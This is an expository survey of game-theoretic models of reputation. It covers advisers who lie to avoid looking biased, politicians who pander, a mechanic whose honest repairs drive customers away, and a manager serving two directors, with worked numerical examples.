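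| Listener tracks it, good adviser is honest | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| Listener tracks it, adviser babbles | 0.250 | 0.229 |

In this example, almost all the benefit comes from discipline. Sorting is worth less than 0.001 because one message reveals little about the adviser's type. When the adviser babbles, both benefits disappear and the listener loses the information that a good adviser would have given him. He would then do better to promise to forget what she said, if she could trust that promise.

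### What the result depends on

In Morris's model, the listener cannot pay the adviser for being right or commit in advance to how he will respond to each message, though he would generally want to do one or the other. The model therefore fits public debate better than a consulting contract, but Morris argues that many bosses and editors do not reward accuracy directly either.

The adviser's information also has to be soft, meaning that she cannot prove what she saw and may be honestly mistaken. If her signal were always correct, the listener could treat anyone whose message turned out to be false as bad, so an adviser who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. She would also tell the truth if she could show him her evidence afterwards.

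A good adviser in the model has no objection to lying in itself. Morris notes that an adviser who liked telling the truth, even to a listener who didn't believe her, would find it easier to distinguish herself, because the drawback of lying would no longer disappear as lying became more common. Some students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment seemed to have this preference.

The result also requires everyone to know which way a bad adviser is biased. In earlier models by Joel Sobel and by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, a bad adviser wants the listener to make the wrong decision whatever the state. Neither message is then suspicious in itself, and a good adviser loses nothing by being honest.

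### Suspicions in opposite directions

Morris also considers a listener who thinks a bad adviser could lean either way. If the two biases are equally likely, there is always an equilibrium in which a good adviser tells the truth. Suppose the adviser is good with probability 1/2, biased towards 1 with probability 1/4, and biased towards 0 with probability 1/4, and that biased advisers always recommend what they want. If γ is 3/4, an adviser has a reputation of 0.60 if she turns out to be right and 0.33 if wrong, whichever message she sent. An adviser who sees 1 can expect a reputation of 0.53 if she says so and 0.40 if she lies.

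The two suspicions have to be roughly balanced. If the listener sees a 40% chance that the adviser is biased towards 1 and only a 10% chance that the adviser is biased towards 0, an adviser who sees 1 can expect 0.42 from telling the truth and 0.61 from lying.

Two audiences may each suspect only one bias, in opposite directions, as when some people think an AI developer's warnings are hype and others think they understate the danger. Morris does not model this, but his numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the first audience suspects a bias towards 1, the second suspects a bias towards 0, both hear the same statement, and each revises its belief as in the first table. If an adviser sees 1, telling the truth rather than lying lowers her expected reputation with the first audience by 0.25 and raises it with the second by 0.34. The gain is larger because she is probably right, and the second audience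 would be especially suspicious of a 0 that proved wrong. Her reputation therefore gives her a reason to be honest if she cares equally about the two audiences, but not once the first matters to her about 1.35 times as much as the second.

So opposed suspicions can protect honest advice that a single suspicion would suppress. But Morris warns that the result for two-way bias depends heavily on there being only two signals. With more signals, messages would cluster in the middle, and the listener would lose information in a different way. For example, an adviser might rate a danger from 1 to 5. If a 5 makes advisers look like alarmists and a 1 makes them look like apologists, an honest adviser who observes either may report a 3, and the listener then learns very little from a 3. Opposed suspicions may therefore encourage honesty more in yes-or-no answers than in estimates.

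Loury (2026) is more pessimistic about speakers with several audiences, arguing in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that the harshest audience determines the risk of speaking. One of his examples is the debate over whether Israel's conduct in Gaza amounts to genocide. A scholar who doubts that the term applies may fear looking like an apologist for atrocity, while one who thinks it applies may fear accusations of antisemitism. According to Loury, some people on each side say nothing, and others choose terms such as "collective punishment" because these carry different risks. This resembles Morris's clustering in the middle, although Loury illustrates the pattern without measuring it.

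The disagreement depends partly on whether one audience's approval can make up for another's suspicion. It can in the calculation above, where the adviser adds up her two reputations, but not if either audience can end her career. Morris's adviser also has to say 0 or 1, whereas a real adviser who faces serious penalties on both sides can keep quiet.

### Experts who choose the offensive side

*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that an unbiased expert may take an offensive position she knows is wrong because doing so improves her reputation. Offensive advice is therefore not necessarily sincere, although it would seem to be if giving it damaged the expert's reputation.

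With only two periods, an adviser cannot improve her reputation by falsely saying 1. If she could, a bad adviser would have even more reason to do it than a good one, since she would also get the higher decision she wants. Saying 1 would then look bad again.

In their 2014 working paper, Chen and Ishida add a third period and a third type of adviser, who always tells the truth. Advisers in this version know the state. Suppose the first state is 0. The truth-teller says 0. A bad adviser usually says 0 too, so that the listener may take her for a truth-teller and believe her in the second period, when she can mislead him. A good adviser says 1. This proves she is not a truth-teller, so the listener ignores her in the second period. But it also sets her apart from most of the bad advisers, so he trusts her in the third.

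Suppose that 40% of advisers are truth-tellers, 40% are good and 20% are bad. Suppose also that the first decision matters very little to anyone, that bad advisers care ten times as much about the second period as about the third, and that good advisers care mainly about the third. With the payoffs in Chen and Ishida's example, a bad adviser who sees 0 says 0 about 92% of the time. The listener starts out 80% sure that the adviser is not bad. That confidence falls to about 68% if the adviser correctly says 0 and rises to about 96% if the adviser falsely says 1.

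The conditions for this are demanding. Truth-tellers must be common enough that bad advisers want to pass for them, and good advisers must put a heavy weight on the last period. Chen and Ishida also assume that the listener's possible gain when the state is 1 has no upper limit. The false statement can then leave the listener better off overall, because the benefit of being sure of the adviser in the last period can outweigh the harm from one bad decision early on. The last-period payoff in their example is proportional to 1/(1 − λ), where λ is now the probability that the adviser is not bad, so a rise from 80% to 96% multiplies it by five.

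### Politicians who pander

Elected officials can have a similar reason to act against their own judgement. In *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole 2004), an official knows which of two policies is better for voters, who know only which is more likely to be better. The official may share the voters' aims or have opposite ones. If she values a second term more than getting her preferred policy now, and voters will not find out before the election whether she chose well, she picks the popular policy regardless of what she knows. Voters learn nothing about her and get the policy they would have chosen without her. If they are likely enough to learn the truth before the election, she can do best by choosing the better policy. Learning the truth helps voters in this model because the official is never honestly mistaken, so a bad policy reveals bad aims. Morris's listener also always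 learns the truth, but he cannot tell whether wrong advice came from bias or bad luck.

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts had published a related model in 2001. Maskin and Tirole describe the incumbent in that model as wanting to look competent rather than well-intentioned. Snyder (2011), in an article about Shotts's research, gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California. Warren denounced a plan to make university staff sign loyalty oaths, but seven months later, facing re-election, he proposed an oath for all state employees. Scott Ashworth and Shotts later traced such behaviour to an uneven burden of proof. Voters re-elect an incumbent who makes a popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who makes an unpopular choice only if events prove it right.

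An official may also pander to several groups at once. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole study an official who spends money on particular interest groups to show that she shares their concerns. This spending widens the public deficit if voters cannot see its effect on the deficit, or if they already know how much she likes to spend. If they can see the deficit but are unsure how much she likes to spend, she may spend less, because a large deficit would make her look like a spendthrift.

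## The view that reputation can drive away all customers

Morris's adviser loses influence if she looks biased, but her listener keeps asking for her advice. Customers can usually go elsewhere, and *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that a firm can then lose all of them because it cares about its reputation, even if it is honest and nearly everyone believes it is. The paper's example is a car mechanic whose necessary repairs can look dishonest.

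### A mechanic and her record

In each period a new motorist arrives with a car that needs either a tune-up or a new engine. The two are equally likely, and only the mechanic can tell which one the car needs. The motorist can hire her or stay away, which is worth 0 to him. If he hires her, he gains u from the right repair and loses w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. The figures below use u = 1 and w = 2.

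An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one replaces the engine of every car she sees. Later motorists know every earlier hiring decision and repair but never learn whether a repair was necessary.

A motorist who hires a bad mechanic gets the right repair half the time, so he expects (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Let µ be the probability that he puts on the mechanic being bad. If he expects an honest one to do the right repair, hiring is worth

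(1 − µ) × 1 + µ × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5µ,

which is positive as long as µ is below 2/3. (The general cutoff, which Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, derives, is 2u/(u + w).)

Suppose motorists initially put the probability µ that the mechanic is bad at 1%. If they knew nothing about her past repairs, all of them would hire her. An honest mechanic would do the right repair every time and earn 1 per period, and each motorist would have an expected payoff of 0.985. A record of her repairs ought to improve on this, since it could help motorists avoid a bad mechanic.

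A single tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, because a bad mechanic never does them. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, because a bad mechanic is twice as likely to replace an engine as an honest one who gives each car what it needs.

| Engine replacements in a row | Probability that the mechanic is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 39% |
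| 7 | 56% |
| 8 | 72% |

The eighth replacement raises µ above 2/3. After that, nobody hires the mechanic, so she can never do the tune-up that would restore her reputation.

### How trade unravels

Consider an honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row and finds that the eighth car needs a new engine too. (This would be very bad luck. The chance that her first seven cars all need engines is 1 in 128.) If she replaces the engine, she earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. If she does a needless tune-up, she loses 2 now but proves that she is honest, and she earns 1 in every later period. The tune-up therefore costs her 3 today compared with the right repair, and the trade it saves is worth δ/(1 − δ), where δ is her discount factor. She does it if

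δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 3/4.

For other payoffs, the threshold is δ* = (u + w)/(2u + w).

At δ = 0.9 the later trade is worth 9 to the honest mechanic, so she gives the eighth car a tune-up whatever it needs. The eighth motorist foresees this and expects −0.5 from her, the same as from a bad mechanic, who would replace the engine whatever the car needs. He therefore stays away, and would do so even if he were sure that she was honest.

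A seventh replacement would now leave the mechanic with no more customers, so she would give the seventh car a tune-up whatever it needed. The seventh motorist therefore stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to the sixth motorist, the fifth, and so on back to the first, who doesn't hire her either.

All the motorists want the right repair, and so does the honest mechanic. Trade collapses only because motorists could misread an honest repair, and she can rule that out only by harming one of them. (Reputation can also hurt a firm whose two audiences want opposite things, but for a different reason, which has to do with what each audience sees.)

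This argument works even if the mechanic is not perfectly honest up to the critical moment. She might sometimes replace an engine needlessly, which would make each replacement weaker evidence that she is bad. But motorists hire her only if they expect the right repair often enough. With these payoffs, Sperisen's formulas imply that an honest mechanic with any customers must tune up at least a third of the cars that need it. She therefore replaces the engine in at most five of every six cars, and each replacement still raises the odds that she is bad by at least a fifth. Thirty replacements in a row would be enough to drive everyone away.

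### Two versions of the result

The argument so far assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved that she is honest. Ely and Välimäki call this condition renegotiation-proofness. Both sides would gain from trade at that point, so they would not stick to a plan that rules it out. Their first theorem is that if this condition holds and δ is above δ*, motorists never hire the mechanic in any equilibrium. This is true for any nonzero initial probability that she is bad, however small.

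Wolitzky gives a short proof by contradiction. It assumes that motorists sometimes hire the mechanic, and defines µ̄ as the highest level of suspicion µ at which they would. If a motorist hires her when µ is just below µ̄, he must expect her to do necessary tune-ups reasonably often. An engine replacement is therefore strong enough evidence against her to push µ above µ̄, after which nobody hires her again, whereas a tune-up would secure her future business. Because she is patient, she does the tune-up even when the car needs a new engine. But then the motorist would not have hired her, which contradicts the assumption that he did. The theorem also holds if the bad mechanic is a strategic player who profits from each engine she replaces.

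If equilibria need not be renegotiation-proof, a little trade is possible. For example, motorists might hire the mechanic once and never again, whatever she does. She then gains nothing from a needless tune-up, so she does the right repair. But she earns 1 in only one period, so her average payoff per period is just 1 − δ, or 0.1 at δ = 0.9.

Ely and Välimäki prove in their main theorem that the highest average payoff an honest mechanic can get in any such equilibrium falls to 0 as δ approaches 1. If motorists rewarded proof of honesty with plenty of trade, she would harm a customer to provide the proof. They can therefore hire her only rarely, even when they know she is honest.

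In Levine and Fudenberg's result, a patient firm can build the reputation it wants by behaving well for long enough, because customers keep learning about the firm even while they distrust it. The mechanic cannot overcome suspicion this way, because when motorists stay away there are no repairs for anyone to learn from.

### Which other markets can collapse

Ely and colleagues asked which other games have this outcome. Two of their conditions are already familiar. The first is that customers can stay away. The second is that any conduct that would attract customers, and that the firm could credibly choose, can look like a bad type's. They call such conduct "friendly", and they call a signal "bad" if a bad type produces it more often than any other type does. For the mechanic, the friendly action is to give each car what it needs, and the bad signal is an engine replacement.

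The third condition is that the firm has what Ely and colleagues call a temptation: an unfriendly action, such as the needless tune-up, that makes the bad signals less likely and all other signals more likely. The name is slightly misleading, because taking the action may leave the firm worse off today.

If customers think the firm may be a bad type, and do not put too much weight on types that are always friendly, a very patient firm can earn little more than it would with no customers.

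Doctors and stockbrokers may face this problem, but the firm does not have to be an expert. One example is a university teacher with a record of student evaluations. Good teaching earns a good evaluation 90% of the time, and poor teaching earns one 10% of the time. She can also manipulate the evaluations, at a cost, so that they are always good. If students were sure that she was an ordinary teacher, she would teach well and not manipulate the evaluations.

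But suppose students think the teacher might be a bad type who always teaches poorly, so that a run of poor evaluations could empty her class. When she gets close to that point, she will manipulate the next evaluation to make sure it is good, which leaves her no reason to put effort into teaching. Students foresee this and don't enrol.

The effort that deception takes also matters. A stockbroker might falsely announce bad times to avoid looking like someone who always promises good ones. If the false report took more work than an honest one, and he had to prepare it before knowing whether any clients would come, the conditions for collapse would no longer hold.

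### How many trustworthy mechanics it takes

Even the honest mechanic in this model will harm a customer to save her business. Trade would survive if enough mechanics did the right repair every time, whatever the effect on their reputations.

With u = 1 and w = 2, "enough" means more than a third. At exactly a third, a motorist who expects nothing useful from the other two thirds breaks even, because 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0. Above that share, he hires the mechanic even if he expects an ordinary honest one to do needless tune-ups. An ordinary honest mechanic can then prove herself by giving her first car a tune-up whatever it needs. She expects to lose 0.5 on that car and earns 1 in every later period, so at δ = 0.9 she can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0.85.

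A smaller share of mechanics who always do the right repair helps much less. Suppose that share is 10%, while 1% of mechanics are bad and the other 89% are ordinary honest mechanics. After seven engine replacements in a row, the probability that the mechanic is bad is 56%, as before, and the probability that she always does the right repair has fallen to about 4%. If the eighth motorist expects an ordinary honest mechanic to do a needless tune-up, he still stays away, and the unravelling can start at the same point.

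Ely and colleagues also prove that when bad and fully trustworthy mechanics are both rare, trade survives only if the trustworthy outnumber the bad by a ratio that grows without limit as both groups shrink. An ordinary honest mechanic who is close to losing her customers still wants to show that she isn't bad, and a small chance that she is fully trustworthy doesn't change this.

Sperisen suggests that the danger may vary between professions. In a Gallup survey from 2013, 69% of respondents rated the honesty of doctors as high or very high, compared with 29% for car mechanics and 20% for lawyers. (These figures count respondents rather than honest mechanics, so they can't be compared directly with the threshold of a third.)

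### Finding out whether the repair worked

Ely and colleagues show that if the mechanic can make honest mistakes, however rare, motorists cannot avoid the problem by asking whether earlier cars ran properly after repair.

Suppose an honest mechanic's diagnosis is wrong 5% of the time. She then replaces the engine successfully on 47.5% of cars and unsuccessfully on 2.5%. For a bad mechanic, both figures are 50%. By Bayes' rule, a failed replacement multiplies the odds that a mechanic is bad by 20, so two failures raise µ from 1% to 80%. A successful replacement also raises the odds, but only by about 5%.

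At some level of suspicion, therefore, one more engine replacement would still drive customers away, even if it worked. An honest mechanic who reaches that level has the same reason as before to do a needless tune-up. If she never made mistakes, both types would do successful replacements equally often, so a successful replacement would not make customers more suspicious. She could then keep doing the right repair without fear of losing them.

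### Markets that survive

Ely and colleagues also give examples in which reputation is not bad. If customers can see exactly what the firm chose to do, good conduct never produces a bad signal, so the firm has no reason to avoid good conduct to protect its reputation.

A mechanic might also hand out money, which the bad mechanic in the model never does. A gift of 0.5 would cover what a motorist expects to lose from a mechanic who does the same repair on every car, so he would come whatever he expected her to do. She gives the money once, everyone learns that she isn't bad, and normal trade follows. (Ely and colleagues add that a gift too small to attract motorists by itself would make no difference. But an honest mechanic who gave a small gift along with the right repair would also set herself apart from the bad type, so it seems that this should work too.)

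Customers may be able to punish a firm more severely than by leaving. If they would do this to a firm they caught giving in to temptation, the firm may prefer to behave well and risk a bad reputation.

The problem also disappears in some markets where the record contains everything that customers care about. If a product either works or fails and every customer's result is public, the firm can reduce its recorded failures only by giving customers more products that work. The mechanic's record, by contrast, doesn't show whether a motorist's car needed the repair, which is the one thing the motorist cares about.

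Most situations where a firm privately chooses how hard to work are safe from this problem for a similar reason. Slacking usually makes some good result less likely, so it doesn't improve the firm's record. An exception arises when customers want something in the middle and would leave if they expected either extreme. For example, a doctor whose patients suspect overprescribing might harm them by prescribing too little.

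### Customers who forget

Motorists in the model know the mechanic's whole history. Sperisen asks what happens if they know only part of it, as when a review site shows the latest few reviews.

With the numbers used here, a record of the last seven periods or fewer is short enough to keep the market from collapsing. Even seven engine replacements leave µ at 56%, so motorists keep hiring, and there is an equilibrium in which an honest mechanic always does the right repair. But the record is useless to motorists because it never gives them a reason to avoid a mechanic, and a bad one keeps her customers too.

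A longer record can bring back the collapse, even if no motorist can see all the way to the beginning. If early motorists stop hiring the mechanic, later ones see that nobody has hired her and stay away themselves, and those who come after them see this in turn. Sperisen calls this an echo. The collapse is certain for a patient enough mechanic if the record covers more than

(2 + w/u) × L − 1

periods, where L is the number of replacements that would drive customers away under any behaviour they would accept. That number was thirty in the example above, so the formula gives 119. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, concludes that no length in between lets customers learn something useful without also tempting the mechanic.

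Word of mouth works better. Suppose a motorist hears about the last job with probability λ, about the one before it with probability λ², and so on. If λ is below 1/(3δ), an honest mechanic does the right repair in every equilibrium. At λ = 1/3, which meets this condition, an average of 0.5 later customers hear about each repair.

The mechanic still loses 3 today by doing a needless tune-up. Its effect on later trade, including indirect reactions, is worth at most 3/(3 − 2δ), or 2.5 at δ = 0.9, so she has no reason to do it. A few motorists happen to hear about enough engine replacements to avoid a bad mechanic. They do better than they would with no information, and much better than with a complete record. If λ is close to 1, nearly all motorists hear about nearly every repair, and trade collapses again.

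### Customers who return

Each motorist also buys only once, so none will accept a bad deal to learn something for next time. Ely and Välimäki show that trade can survive if customers take a long view too. A customer who expects to come back may put up with some losses while he finds out what kind of mechanic he has.

This escape does not always work. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, found a similar collapse with a long-lived client who sees how every piece of work turns out. In their model, the expert wants only to keep the client's interest. A good expert sometimes has a good idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a risky one, which may fail and isn't worth trying on average. A bad expert never has either and can only bluff, which always fails. The expert could be a news website that needs visitors every day but gets a solid story only now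 and then, or a scientist at a drug company who recommends a costly trial to look innovative.

In each period the client pays to keep the expert on, gains 1 from a success and loses some amount from a failure. Suppose that this loss is also 1, that keeping the expert costs 0.05 per period, and that the client's discount factor is 0.8. A good expert has a good idea in 20% of periods and a risky one in 40%, and one risky idea in ten succeeds. A client who knew that the expert was good could earn 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 per period, because the expert would not need to prove their ability and could act only on good ideas.

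Now suppose that the client is only 90% sure, and hires the expert for a trial period, after which she will keep him only if he has had a success. A good expert will try risky ideas as well as good ones, since a failure costs him no more than doing nothing. He succeeds with probability 0.24 and fails with probability 0.36. A success is worth 1.6 to the client, including the later periods in which she can trust him. Even if a bad expert did no harm, she would expect

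0.9 × (0.24 × 1.6 − 0.36 × 1) − 0.05 ≈ −0.03.

Deb and colleagues prove that whenever this sum is zero or less, the client never hires the expert. They assume that she would not drop an expert for good as soon as he had proved himself, which is a weaker version of renegotiation-proofness. A longer trial does not help, because it must eventually reach a last chance, when the client will leave for good unless she sees a success. A good expert will then try anything and a bad one will bluff, so the client expects to lose and would rather not give him that chance. The chance before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier chance in turn.

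In this example the sum is negative unless the client is certain, so the slightest doubt reduces her earnings from 0.15 per period to nothing. Unlike in the mechanic's case, the expert's patience makes no difference. An extremely patient client could still avoid the problem, because the gains from finding a good expert would outweigh the failures before then.

*Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) studies a recommender who may know nothing about the product. It shows that an uninformed recommender's concern for reputation never benefits the consumer and, if strong enough, can end all trade, even when the consumer is long-lived.

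Bonuses for success would not help the client in Deb and colleagues' model, because her expert is already too eager to succeed. Making him share the cost of failures would help, for instance by paying him partly in company stock.

A stranger remedy is for the client and the expert to agree that he will leave after a fixed term, even if he proves excellent. He then has no reason to gamble, and with the numbers above, she would gain 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.13 in the first period. Deb and colleagues see this as an argument for political term limits, which people usually criticise for forcing good politicians out.

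Subscriptions can have a similar effect on a news website, because a site with subscribers doesn't have to win its readers over again with every story. Deb and colleagues quote the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, who wrote in 2019 that, after the magazine introduced a paywall, the articles that attracted subscribers were typically harder to produce.

### Reputation in the laboratory

In *Is Reputation Good or Bad? An Experiment*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) tested whether reputation does this kind of damage. They used games in which one player stayed while the others changed, and in which a reputation could either help the long-lived player or do harm. They also varied whether newcomers could see that player's past choices. They found that reputation was seldom harmful, but that it helped less than the theory predicts. When players' concern for their reputations conflicted with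 their concern for other people, they acted on their concern for other people.

This is evidence against the prediction that trade will collapse, but the mechanic may still have a weaker form of the incentive. The honest mechanic in the model cares about a motorist's loss as if it were her own. At δ = 0.9 she would have to care three times as much to refuse to do a needless tune-up, because the tune-up lowers her payoff by 3 and saves trade worth 9. People who feel that strongly about harming a customer would behave like the fully trustworthy mechanics in Ely and colleagues' version. If such people are as common as the experiment suggests, and customers know it, a mechanic with a run of bad luck could keep her customers without having to cheat one of them.

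## The view that the result depends on what each audience sees

Bar-Isaac and Deb study a firm whose two audiences want opposite things, unlike the mechanic's customers, who all want the same thing. They find that the effect of the firm's reputation depends on what each audience can see. Concern for reputation never leaves the firm worse off, and may help it, when both audiences see everything it does. If each audience sees only the conduct directed at it, that concern never helps the firm and may hurt it. Farrell and Gibbons reached a related conclusion about public and private statements, but in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model the firm's conduct costs money and affects what its audiences expect from it later.

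### A manager with two directors

The paper's main example is a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director. She completes two projects in each period, and each can be a finance project, a marketing project or a mixture. The finance director values a finance project at 1, a mixed one at m and a marketing one at 0, where m lies between 0 and 1. The marketing director has the opposite ranking. Both directors care about both projects.

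The manager is either a finance type or a marketing type, and only she knows which. A project that suits her type costs her nothing, a mixed project costs c, and a project of the opposite kind costs C, which is at least as large as c. Neither type is a commitment type, since both choose their projects freely. The directors initially believe that she is a finance type with probability λ.

Each director pays the manager what he expects her two projects to be worth to him, as buyers would if they bid against each other for a firm's work. The table shows what a finance type earns when m = 0.8, c = 0.3 and C = 0.5 and the directors correctly expect her choice. The figures for a marketing type are the mirror image.

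| Her two projects | Finance director pays | Marketing director pays | Her cost | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both finance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both mixed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| One finance, one marketing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Mixed projects are the best choice here because the directors together value each one at 1.6, compared with 1 for a specialised project. Doing one project of each kind is wasteful because it brings in the same total as two finance projects and costs 0.5 more.

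If the manager worked for only one period, she would do the projects that cost her nothing. The directors would foresee this and pay her 2λ and 2(1 − λ), so without a reputation she earns a total of 2.

Bar-Isaac and Deb look for pure-strategy Markov perfect equilibria, in which nobody randomises and the manager's choices depend only on her type and the directors' current beliefs about it. They also assume that a director who becomes certain of her type never changes his mind. Once both directors are certain, she has no reputation left to protect and does only the projects that cost her nothing.

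### When both directors see both projects

Under common observation, there is always a fully separating equilibrium, in which each type does its own kind of project from the start. The directors learn her type after one period, and she earns 2 per period from then on. Pretending to be the other type would only lower her payoff, because both types earn 2 per period once the directors know them.

There can also be an equilibrium in which both types compromise by doing two mixed projects in every period. The directors then learn nothing about her type and keep paying 1.6 each. A finance type could save 0.6 today by doing two finance projects, but this would reveal her type and reduce her payoff from 2.6 to 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 today, so she keeps compromising. In general, compromise requires

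c ≤ δ(2m − 1),

which is 0.3 ≤ 0.54 in this example. The directors must value a mixed project at more than half of what they would pay for their favourite, since otherwise 2m − 1 is not positive.

The manager cannot get stuck in a compromise that makes her worse off, because compromise gives her a payoff above 2 whenever c is below 2m − 1, and the condition above is stricter. The same is true of a hybrid in which both types do one mixed project and one project for a particular director. This hybrid requires c + C ≤ δ(2m − 1), which fails here because the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.54.

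Catering to both directors, by doing one finance project and one marketing project in every period, is impossible under common observation. The directors would together pay 2. But a finance type who did two finance projects instead would still receive 2 in later periods, all from the finance director, and would save C every time. She would therefore stop catering no matter how small C was.

These results come from the 2013 working paper. In the abstract of the 2014 published version, Bar-Isaac and Deb state the claim about common observation slightly more cautiously, saying that the payoff per period is higher "in the long run".

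### When each director sees one project

Compromise breaks down under separate observation, where the finance director sees only the first project and the marketing director sees only the second, although each still cares about both.

Even if the directors expect mixed projects, a finance type can do a finance project where the finance director will see it and the marketing director won't. She gives up nothing by doing this, and it convinces the finance director that she is the type he prefers. So a finance type never does a mixed project for him. A marketing type then won't do one for him either, because he would know that only a marketing type would do it. Since he would identify her either way, she would rather do a marketing project, which also requires her to give up nothing. The same argument applies to the marketing director, with the types reversed.

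Both types can now cater to both directors. Each director sees the kind of project he likes, but he knows both types would show it to him, so he learns nothing from it. He also knows the project he can't see is probably meant for his colleague, and he pays only 1.

A finance type who caters to both directors earns 1.5 per period. She could save 0.5 today by doing a finance project where the marketing director can see it, but he would then stop paying her. The finance director would not see the change, so he would go on paying 1. She would therefore earn 1 instead of 1.5 in every later period, a loss worth 4.5 today. In general, catering to both requires C ≤ δ.

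The manager therefore spends 0.5 per period on an act that raises nobody's payments. She would do better if the directors expected her to do only her own kind of project, but that expectation would not last. A finance type could do a single marketing project for the marketing director, at a cost of 0.5. He would take her for a marketing type, the finance director would still take her for a finance type, and each would pay her 2 from then on. The extra 2 per period is worth 18 today, so full separation requires

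C ≥ 2δ/(1 − δ) = 18.

The next table shows the three main patterns for δ = 0.9 and m = 0.8, with payoffs calculated using c = 0.3 and C = 0.5.

| Pattern | Common observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Always possible, pays 2 | Needs C ≥ 18 |
| Compromise | Needs c ≤ 0.54, pays 2.6 | Impossible |
| Catering to both | Impossible | Needs C ≤ 0.9, pays 1.5 |

With these numbers, catering is the only equilibrium of this kind under separate observation. The manager would be better off if the opposite kind of project cost her 20 instead of 0.5, because nobody would then suspect her of catering, and she would earn 2 without ever paying the 20.

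Both directors know exactly what they think of each kind of project, and letting them see all of the manager's work would be enough to end the catering. The problem differs from that of Morris's adviser and the mechanic, whose honest conduct looks bad.

### Could a longer record help?

Under common observation, Levine and Fudenberg's theorem about patient firms also applies to the manager. If the directors put some probability on her being a type who always does mixed projects, she can imitate that type and earn close to 2.6 per period, as long as she is patient enough.

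Under separate observation, a finance type would be tempted to do finance projects for the finance director and mixed ones only for the marketing director. She might convince each director that all her work was like the part he saw. She would then receive 2 from one and 1.6 from the other, which leaves 3.3 after subtracting the 0.3 cost of the mixed project. (The working paper subtracts the cost of two mixed projects, apparently by mistake.) The directors can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust a record when each has seen only half of it. Bar-Isaac and Deb conclude that commitment types do not overturn their result, but they only sketch the argument and do not fully prove it. The argument also assumes that a manager with a fixed habit would usually treat both directors alike.

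The results on compromise are less complete if the manager can randomise. Bar-Isaac and Deb's earlier draft, *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2012), said that randomising would make no difference. The 2013 paper proves only that compromise under separate observation cannot last forever, and adds that it disappears as the manager becomes extremely patient.

Real audiences often see some of what a firm does for other audiences. Bar-Isaac and Deb considered a version in which each director always sees his own project and sees the other director's with some probability. They report that the results are a mixture of the two extreme cases, but do not say how much each director has to see before compromise becomes possible.

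### Serving only one director

If the manager cannot let both directors see everything, she may do better by giving up one of them, for example by arranging for only the finance director to pay her. Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest that audiences may find it easier to check who pays a firm than what the firm does.

A manager who knows her type can choose the director who suits her. Her choice reveals her type, and she earns 2 per period instead of 1.5.

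The decision is harder if she has to make it before she knows her type, as a new firm might choose its market before finding out what it is good at. Suppose she commits herself to the finance director, who still sees only her first project. If she turns out to be a finance type, she does two finance projects. If she turns out to be a marketing type, she does a finance project where he is looking and a marketing project where he isn't. He expects this and pays 1 + λ. She has to pay C only if she is a marketing type, so she expects to earn

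1 + λ − (1 − λ)C.

This is more than the 2 − C she would earn by catering to both if

λ > 1/(1 + C),

or about 0.67 when C is 0.5. At λ = 0.8 she expects 1.7 from serving the finance director alone, compared with 1.5 from serving both. At λ = 0.5 she expects only 1.25, so she keeps both. By symmetry, she should serve only the marketing director if λ is below about 0.33.

Business writers also advise firms to focus on one kind of customer, usually because serving different kinds well would require contradictory ways of working. In this model, a firm can have a reason to focus even if it can serve everyone well, because customers who can't see all of its work may suspect that the hidden part suits somebody else, and pay less.

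### When a middling reputation is worth most

In the compromise equilibrium, the manager earns 2.6 per period while the directors are unsure of her type and 2 once they know it. Her most valuable reputation is therefore one that leaves them unsure. Showing a preference would lower her future earnings by revealing her type. Once the directors know she is a finance type, she has no reputation to protect, so both expect finance projects.

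In many models of reputation, including Cabral's model of a seller, good conduct gradually reveals a firm's type, and the firm then loses its incentive to behave well. The manager's compromise does not reveal the manager's type, so the incentive to compromise can last indefinitely.

But in the model, a manager earns the same whether the directors have a little doubt about her type or a lot. She earns 2.6 if they think she is 99% likely to be a finance type, just as she would at 50%. This seems unrealistic, and it follows from the assumption that her choices depend only on beliefs about her type. If they could also depend on her record, a manager whom everyone knew to be a finance type could keep compromising because a single lapse would end the arrangement. The condition would again be c ≤ δ(2m − 1), and doubt about her type would no longer be necessary.

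In a lecture on reputation in markets, Wolitzky (2024) argues that restricting attention to Markov perfect equilibria is reasonable in a descriptive model but problematic as a way of deciding which equilibrium to expect. The manager's case already has this problem under common observation, where both compromise and full separation are possible and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

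The 2012 draft also studies the value of a middling reputation in a simpler setting, which Bar-Isaac and Deb developed in their companion paper on what counts as a good reputation. In this version the firm does not know its own type. Its audience sees a result that combines the firm's type, its effort and luck, and then pays according to what it now believes. The firm's best effort satisfies

marginal cost of effort = average slope of the reward/(h + 1).

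The reward is what the firm earns at each possible reputation, and its slope is averaged over the reputations the firm might end up with. The number h measures how firmly the audience held its initial belief. When that belief is firmer, the firm has less to gain from a given slope.

If the reward rises in a straight line with reputation, the slope is the same everywhere, so a firm's effort does not depend on its current reputation. This is the standard result for one audience. If the reward peaks at an intermediate reputation, the slope is positive below the peak and negative above it, so firms below the peak push their reputations up and firms above it push theirs down.

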